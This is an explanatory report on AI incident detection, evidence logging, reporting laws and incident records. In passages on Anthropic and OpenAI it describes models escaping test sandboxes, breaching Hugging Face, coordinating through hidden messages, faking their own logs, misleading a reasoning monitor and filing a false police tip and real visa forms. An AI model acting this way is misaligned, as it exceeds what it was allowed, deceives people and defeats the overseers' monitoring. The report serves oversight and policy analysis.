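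Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent to speed up that search, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents spanned seven test runs, or about one transcript in 69 million, so they were far rarer than the incidents in the worked example.

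The simple scan checked for signs that a model had reached an outside system, rather than for bad behaviour. A model can't break into a system without reaching it, so the scan could safely discard 98% of the transcripts, provided that it detected every sign of access. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones the search missed. Claude may also have blind spots when it reviews the work of other Claude models. Because Anthropic reported only on cases at least as serious as the four, the result does not rule out milder incidents.

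Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors did so reliably. Another new set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model had described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor's verdict followed that description, so the two made related errors. The tests were easier than real use because Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

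A correct alert is useless if a reviewer dismisses it. Anthropic uses automated checks to find flaws in the tasks on which it trains its models. In August it acknowledged that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. The same could easily happen with incident alerts when reviewers know that 12 out of 13 are false.

### Incidents that people report first

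Sidhu and colleagues cite the finding that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. It comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), who used Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They selected incidents at generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, along with others whose titles included words like "GPT" or "LLM", and left out any that engineers were still working on. They compared the resulting hundreds of thousands of incidents with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

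| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

"People" here means engineers as well as customers. Chen and colleagues attribute the high share partly to the services being new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

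An incident in this study is usually a service failure rather than a case of harm. Of the serious incidents examined closely, 49.8% involved slow or unreliable performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a malfunctioning content filter. Users often reported the invalid output. The pharmacy overdose would belong in this group, since the agent responded promptly and without any technical error. A monitor that measures speed and failed requests would not have flagged it. So for harmful output, the share of incidents reported by people may well be higher than 38.3%.

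The 11.0% from Chen and colleagues is the share of alarms that were false, while the 0.1% in the worked example is the share of harmless sessions that set off an alarm, so the two figures are not comparable. In the example, 99.9% of the fast classifier's alarms would be false. Microsoft's monitors have an easier task because they detect sustained failures. One of them raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour.

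The study covers one company, and its data end in February 2024, so monitoring may have improved since. It also can't include incidents that nobody reported, so although monitors detected 61.7% of the recorded incidents, their share of all incidents must have been lower.

### What evidence to keep

Once a company has found an incident, it needs to know why it happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that investigators use for human error in fields such as aviation. They look for causes in three places:

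- **The system:** its training, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", which is the code that connects the model to its tools
- **The context:** the particular task, tools and information, including a vague request or a web page with hidden instructions
- **The agent's handling of the task:** what it overlooked, misunderstood, decided wrongly or carried out wrongly

They call the last group "cognitive errors", but they mean observable behaviour and make no claim that agents think as people do.

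Suppose the doctor's note in the pharmacy case read "5 mg, previously 10 mg", and the agent approved 10 mg. If the scanning software had cut off the start of the line, the problem was in the context. If the agent had the full line and took 10 mg as the new dose, it misunderstood the note. If its written reasoning mentioned that the note was unclear and it approved the dose anyway, it made a bad decision. If it settled on 5 mg but typed 10 into the form, it decided correctly but made an error in carrying out the decision. The pharmacy would need a different fix in each case, even though the patient gets the same tablets.

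To tell these apart, an investigator needs three kinds of evidence. Activity logs record every input to and output from the model and the other components, with times and identifiers. They include the doctor's note as the agent received it, the agent's written reasoning and the approval itself. System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and scaffolding and lists recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned, any errors, and its state before and after the agent used it.

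Ezell and colleagues would limit an incident report to the model version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete logs and the record of changes in case investigators asked for them. After a severe incident, investigators might also need access to the model itself to re-run the session.

A model's written reasoning isn't enough by itself to establish what the model believed. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had repeatedly written. It then re-ran the sessions from various points with altered evidence. In the most serious case, clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its earlier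 claims about what Claude believed were too strong. It could not have made this correction without the full inputs and the right version of the model.

Outsiders rarely have such evidence. When Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, they could learn from the public advisories what had happened but not why the agent complied. The logs might show whether it mistook the hidden instruction for a user's request or recognised that it was malicious and followed it anyway.

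A single organisation may not have all the logs either. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that both an agent's deployer and a tool's provider can record the agent's use of the tool. The deployer's log may be more useful for understanding how the tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the provider's log for understanding the effects of the tool itself. In the pharmacy case, the supplier of the scanning software might be the only one able to confirm that half a line was missing.

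The federal guide lists two practices under "Respond": collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and mitigating and shutting down undesired activity. These can conflict, because switching off an agent may erase the state of its tools, such as a half-completed form. Logs may also disappear with the machine if a company follows the guide's advice to use single-use infrastructure where possible. A company should therefore copy logs to a separate place while the agent is running, so that it can stop the harm without losing the evidence. The guide also recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which can provide a record outside the agent's environment.

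### What logging costs in privacy

Complete logs of the pharmacy's agent would contain names, prescriptions, doctors' notes and anything patients had typed, so they would amount to a second set of medical records. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited period, extending it if an investigation begins, and allowing longer periods for riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions.

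How long that period should be depends on how quickly the company finds incidents. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. The pharmacist opened the log 21 days after the overdose, nine days before a 30-day limit would have expired. Under Google's "no-logging" option, which *Visibility into AI Agents* describes as keeping logs for 72 hours, the log would have been gone after 6 March. By the time the family sued in July, even a 30-day log would have been gone unless someone had arranged in March to keep it longer.

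Some customers don't want any logs kept. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered approved customers agreements under which the companies store no data by default. Fast classifiers can still check live traffic, but nobody can review old sessions or fully reconstruct an incident. Ezell and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest strict rules about which customers qualify, which could at least reduce misuse.

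Removing names only partly protects privacy. A rare disease, a small town and a date of admission may be enough to identify a patient. Sidhu and colleagues warn that, given research on re-identification attacks, privacy concerns remain even when companies replace names with codes or combine many people's data.

False alarms also intrude on users' privacy. If people checked every alert from the fast classifier in the worked example, they would read about 10,000 harmless sessions a day. With the slower classifier, they would read about 100 a day, which is still more than 36,000 a year, and some of those sessions would contain things that users had never told anyone else. Better precision therefore protects users as well as saving staff time, and companies should count both benefits when they decide how much to spend on it.

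### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour the company had found in its logs. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

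Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip after it was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page did not describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

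The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police in early October. *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, puts this notice nine days after the discovery and 81 days after the tip, or about 7 October. On that count, 89% of the time between the tip and the notice passed before Anthropic found the tip.

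It is harder to tell how long Anthropic took to detect the visa applications. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the models submitted 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's live website after practice versions failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and reports that Anthropic notified US officials in early October. Detecting the applications and notifying officials therefore took four to five months for the first and one to just over two months for the others. The State Department had not processed any of them when Anthropic found them.

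A live check on form submissions could have stopped the tip before it reached the police. The classifier that Anthropic announced in August might not have stopped it, even if it had been running in July, because it is designed to detect escapes and unexpected internet access, and this model was on the live web by design. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions might also have missed the tip, since the instructions allowed the model to submit forms. A better rule would hold any submission to a police, court or immigration website until a person approves it. Few legitimate tests should need to make such submissions, so the rule would produce few false alarms.

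A weekly automated review of every transcript could have cut the detection delay from 72 days to about a week. Reviewing only a sample would probably have missed the tip, which was a single event. But a random 10% sample would have had an 86% chance of including at least one of the August visa applications, if each was in a separate session.

The visa case also shows that slow detection can let an incident recur. If a weekly review had caught the May application, Anthropic would have had at least seven weeks to change what its agents did when a practice site failed to load, and could have prevented the 19 applications in August.

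The police were unlikely to alert Anthropic to the tip. The notification email went to spam, and a detective who had read it would have had no obvious reason to suspect an AI company's test. If test agents identified themselves and gave a contact address in every form they submitted, recipients could report a mistake the same day. But the tests would be less realistic, because some websites would treat an identified agent differently.

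Faster notification would have saved at most about nine days, which is still a long time to leave a false statement in a murder file. A company can prepare for such calls by deciding who makes them and what that person needs to establish first.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This prevents further incidents of the same kind, but the company will learn less about how its agents behave on real websites while access is off.

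## Reports that the law requires

A company's logs usually hold the best evidence about an AI incident, and a reporting law can make the company give some of it to an authority. The deadline usually runs from when the company discovers the incident, so slow detection delays the report. As of December 2026, these laws provide little data because some of the duties have not taken effect and the others cover few kinds of event. One of the best-known AI incidents of the year, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, may not have been covered by any of them.

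### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models on which many of those systems run.

The European Union's *Article 73* covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must report any "serious incident" to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

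Suppose this duty had applied to the pharmacy's agent. The developer heard about the overdose on 31 March, so its report would have been due by 15 April at the latest, almost four weeks before the newspaper's story. (If EU law treated the agent as a medical device, the older reporting rules for such devices would largely apply instead.)

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but probably no provider has to report anything under it yet, because no system is legally high-risk until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed those rules without changing Article 73's date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

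The amending law's clause on older systems supports the same reading, though the law doesn't state it explicitly. If a high-risk system goes on the market before the new dates, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that went on sale this year could therefore stay outside Article 73 for a long time. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

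Providers also lack final guidance. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the postponement.

Some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. With some exceptions, this applies when one company has built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority in the provider's country. So reports about several of the largest developers' products would go to one office instead of being spread across 27 countries.

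The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 does. Companies that sign the code promise a first report within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

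### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public also have a way to report incidents under the law.

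The public will learn little from these reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES will instead write an annual, anonymised summary for the governor and the legislature, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If that summary mentions two cases of deception without names or dates, the editors of a public database won't be able to tell whether the database already includes those cases.

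Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The default schedule is every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. State officials may therefore learn about potential problems inside a company more often than about actual incidents there.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California. An earlier version of the New York law set a much higher bar of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a new state agency, DIGIT, that will monitor incidents and enforce the law.

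| | EU: Article 73 | EU: general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most powerful models | Frontier developers (the public may also report) | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | As in California |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
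| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | DIGIT |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Annual anonymised summary | Annual report by the state |
| Position in December 2026 | Formally applies, but probably binds nobody until December 2027 | In force | In force | Starts in January 2027 |

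### The federal government

Fischer and Presta found that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. The White House has tried to obtain such reports by other means. Hoefer recounts that on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications, the new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to remedy any harm without delay. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

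The Force itself can't compel anyone. It has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). But its leaders hold power through their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from test environments. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that don't cooperate, according to *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* (The Information). Because of these powers, a company might well comply with a demand from the Force even if it could legally refuse.

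"Immediately" is also harder to apply than a number of days, because it leaves unclear when the duty to report begins. In the earlier worked example, a company that reported every alert at once would send the government 12 false alarms for each real incident, while one that investigated first might take weeks to report.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael took on the job of building a reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems.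 NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guide the day after the meeting.

By mid-November the administration may have softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report incidents, and that Michael was still working on the reporting protocols. This is weak evidence because Emergent sells AI software tools and its article gives conflicting dates for the meeting.

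Michael's protocols could still change reporting in California. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the two are about equally strict. Companies could then satisfy state law by reporting to the federal government, and California might no longer receive the data.

### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular online library of open-source AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from hacking. The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages.

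The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own test.

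METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, summarised their findings in September. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

This was clearly a control incident under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. But that definition comes from a voluntary guide, and the legal definitions are narrower.

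| Wording that would make the breach reportable | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **California:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injuries | Not met |
| **California:** harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Nowhere near the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not met |
| **California:** loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injuries | Not met |
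| **California:** deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behaviour", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents faked logs during a test of hacking | Open to dispute |
| **EU:** death or "serious harm to a person's health" | No reported injuries | Not met |
| **EU:** "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face stopped the attack | Not met |
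| **EU:** infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | Depends largely on whether the agents exposed personal data | Doubtful |
| **EU:** "serious harm to property or the environment" | Agents broke into servers and a database | Doubtful |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A loss of control meets it only if it causes "death or bodily injury". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

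It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies, because it does not require any harm. KQED attributes the result partly to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations. That exclusion appears only in this clause and covers deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Whether the clause applies therefore seems to depend on its last words, "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers made no catastrophe more likely. But 700 agents had attacked a company together, and some had falsified the records that OpenAI would use to catch them, which is a reasonable warning sign of something worse.

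METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after Snow spoke. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't settle whether this incident met the clause on deception.

The New York and Illinois laws would probably have led to the same result as California's, because their 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that a company has to report.

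In the EU, Article 73 would not have applied even without the postponement, because models in an internal hacking test are not a high-risk system on the market. The duty for general-purpose models is less clear. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta doubt that the law required this, given the four kinds of harm in the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline specifically for reporting such breaches. The AI Office judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU received a report and California did not because the EU's wording is looser, the company was willing and the regulator was active.

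No clause of California's definition would cover the pharmacy overdose. The patient suffered a bodily injury, but nobody had stolen the model's weights or lost control of the agent. The EU's definition would cover it, because internal bleeding that puts someone in hospital is serious harm to health. Even a complete set of Californian reports would therefore omit most of the everyday harm in the public databases.

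According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Mission Local also reports that autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident Reuters connected to OpenAI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When there are no reports, an outsider can't tell whether companies had nothing to report or failed to report incidents.

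### How much companies should have to report

Many people now want a broader law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI also opposed the bill, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has since asked for a stronger SB 53.

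GovAI, a research organisation, made the most detailed proposal in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near-misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses
- require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent behind it
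- specify what data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- make developers plan and carry out fixes, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry

The first two would fill the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. A smaller change to SB 53 would fill much of the same gap. If lawmakers deleted "causing death or bodily injury" from the clause on loss of control, a company would have to report every loss of control of a frontier model, including during tests. Lawmakers would then need to define loss of control carefully, because death or injury would no longer separate serious cases from trivial ones.

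One argument for independent investigation is that OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine. The investigators could look at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing any outside investigation, but the public still doesn't know what the company knew in May or why its tests continued, which a regulator with the power to investigate could ask. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation even when a company reports an incident.

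The faked logs are a good reason to specify which data a company must keep. If an agent can edit the only record of its actions, a report based on that record may be wrong even when the company is honest.

#### The burden on recipients

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near-misses in its working definition of an incident and lists uses for incident reports, such as testing safeguards and estimating risks for insurers. But including near-misses could greatly increase the number of reports. Most records in the Agent Incident Registry involve no actual harm, and companies' logs must contain many near-misses that never became public. Officials with hundreds of trivial reports to read could overlook an important one.

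California is probably far from having that problem. If every breakout that companies disclosed in 2026 had been reportable, Cal OES would probably have received a few dozen reports at most. If the number grew, companies could report serious near-misses individually and add minor ones to the risk summaries they already send every three months. The state would still need staff who can judge which near-misses are serious.

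#### Deadlines and analysis

In its slides on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. In a May 2026 issue brief, it also called for "timely notification of actionable information". These two aims can conflict because, in the first days after an incident, a company may not know which model was responsible or whether anyone outside the company was affected.

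Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the breach, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

Two-stage reporting would address most of the Forum's concern. Article 73 already allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and a full one later. Under such a rule, a company could meet a 72-hour deadline by reporting what it knew, then take several weeks to find the cause. The Australians would have learned within days that someone had been inside their system, which was what they needed to know first.

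#### Poorly secured tests

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and argues that companies could have prevented the failures by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. If so, a government might prevent more incidents by enforcing those standards than by collecting reports afterward.

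Much of the Hugging Face case fits this explanation. OpenAI ran a hacking test with the safety filters switched off, on a network from which the models could reach the internet. But the models also had to find an unknown flaw. Poor security doesn't explain why agents faked their logs, or why clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour in Anthropic's most serious case. Better-secured tests would have contained these models, but investigators would still need to understand their behaviour, particularly before companies give similar models more access.

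Thallam doesn't oppose reporting and suggests that Congress could set up a regime for it. Thallam's argument is more relevant to what the reports should contain. On a useful form, the company would explain how it had separated its test network from the internet, who had checked the separation, and which existing standard it had failed to meet. The argument also supports GovAI's proposal to cover evaluations, since these failures happened during evaluations.

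#### Open models and agents

Even a broader SB 53 would apply only to companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang think New York's law has the same weakness. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it's used. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs to report from.

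The computing power used to train a model also does not show whether an agent built on it can spend money or approve prescriptions. By early 2026, people could choose from hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were meant to operate in unconstrained environments. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently an agent acts, where it is used and which tools it has, rather than on computing power. They would also extend reporting to the organisations that deploy AI.

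In the pharmacy case, this would require the chain, which had the log and discovered the overdose, to report it. New York's law would not cover the chain, or the agent's developer if the underlying model fell below the threshold. But a duty on deployers would cover thousands of organisations, many of them without lawyers or engineers who know how to describe an AI failure. Matias and Zhang therefore call for common reporting standards and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

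## Building and classifying an incident record

The common reporting standards that Matias and Zhang call for don't exist yet, but the OECD, CSET and the European Commission have each published a detailed draft listing what an incident report should contain. All three cover dates, the AI system, the cause and the harm. They differ on how much detail a report should give and which facts are essential.

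### What goes into a record

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They began with 88 criteria from four sources: the AIID, AIM, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, and its product recalls portal. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 to fill gaps. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) contains CSET's list for a future mandatory scheme. The Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is the form for reports under Article 73.

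| | OECD | CSET | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence (optional) | Timeline of the incident | Start, end, detection, the provider's awareness, submission, next report |
| System | Name, version, task and autonomy (all optional) | Technical documents about the model, the system and its data | EU database number, serial and lot numbers, software and firmware versions |
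| Cause | A compulsory choice, such as "direct cause" or "human error" | Detailed categories from the start | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report |
| Harm | Type and severity (compulsory), quantity (optional) | Type and severity, how often it occurs, whether anyone can remedy it | Legal class of serious incident, estimated number of users affected |

Only seven of the OECD's criteria are compulsory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The OECD wants anyone to be able to file a report, and authorities that adopt the list can make more fields compulsory. The choice is still odd, because the date, the country and the system's name are optional, and an editor needs all three to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Most witnesses know these details at least roughly, but few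 know whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, which they have to state.

The Commission's dates are the most useful of the three sets because anyone can calculate delays from them, which the OECD's single date does not allow. In the pharmacy case, they would be 3 March for the overdose, 24 March for its detection and 31 March for when the developer learned of it.

Other parts of the Commission's form suit physical products better than AI services. The form has a field for a lot number, which a model that runs online doesn't have. It also has a field for the number of users affected. The pharmacy's staff use the agent but the patient doesn't, so a company that reads the field literally could enter zero. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that counts users and non-users separately.

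### First-day facts and later ones

When the pharmacy chain contacts the authority on 31 March, it knows what happened to the patient and when. It may not know which version of the model was running, how many other patients received a wrong dose, or why the agent failed. If the developer took until 30 April to find out, the record would have two versions, both using the three marks that Sidhu and colleagues propose (known, estimated and unknown).

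| Field | Version 1, 31 March | Version 2, 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the overdose | 3 March (known) | 3 March (known) |
| Harm | Internal bleeding (known) | Internal bleeding (known) |
| Patients affected | One (estimated) | Two (known) |
| Model version | Unknown | Version number (known) |
| Cause | Agent misread the note (estimated) | Scanning software cut off half a line (known) |

Each field needs its own mark, because a single rating of "medium confidence" for the whole of version 1 would make the date look less certain than it is and the guess about the cause look more certain. Marking a field "unknown" is also more informative than leaving it blank, which could mean that nobody had checked.

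The old version has to stay available after the update. Otherwise, nobody can check a chart made in early April or establish what the company knew when it first reported. The change of cause matters too, since another pharmacy might have switched to a different agent in April and kept the faulty scanner.

On the Commission's form for high-risk systems, a company marks its report as initial, follow-up or final, and a final report may conclude that the incident was not reportable after all. General-purpose models have a separate template. For these models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the company can provide the root-cause analysis after the initial report but must record which information is missing. The high-risk form also carries a disclaimer that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. A database that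 imports a high-risk report should therefore mark the cause as estimated.

Some fields might never be completed, because the company has no reason to investigate further or lacks the evidence. CSET proposes an independent agency to uncover what reporters could not know at the time.

### Matching reports to events

A simple matching program compares two source reports on their text, dates, places and named parties, gives each comparison a score from 0 to 1, and merges the reports if the weighted total passes a threshold. Suppose text counts for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each, with a threshold of 0.6. The program has three articles to sort:

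- **Article A**, from May, describes the overdose of 3 March.
- **Article B**, from July, covers the family's lawsuit over that overdose. It names the chain and the city where the court sits, but doesn't give the date of the overdose.
- **Article C**, also from May, describes a second patient, who received a double dose from the same chain in a nearby town on 10 March.

| Pair | Text | Dates | Places | Parties | Total | Program's decision | Correct decision |
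|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | Separate | Merge |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | Merge | Separate |

The program gets both pairs wrong. It splits one event into two records because the report of a lawsuit reads differently from the report of a medical accident, and it merges two patients' cases into one record because their stories are nearly identical. No other threshold would get both pairs right, because the pair that belongs together has the lower score. A rule against merging reports that name different victims or give different dates for the harm itself would work better. The threshold could then drop below 0.4 and match the lawsuit to the accident, though an editor would have to check more doubtful pairs.

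Recording one incident as two inflates the count. Merging two incidents into one is more dangerous for anyone deciding whether to send a warning, because it hides a victim and the fact that the fault has happened more than once. Either mistake is easy to undo if the database keeps every source report intact and stores merges as links.

False splits are a large problem in practice. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They attribute much of the duplication to AIM's four-day window, since articles about one event can appear months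 or years apart.

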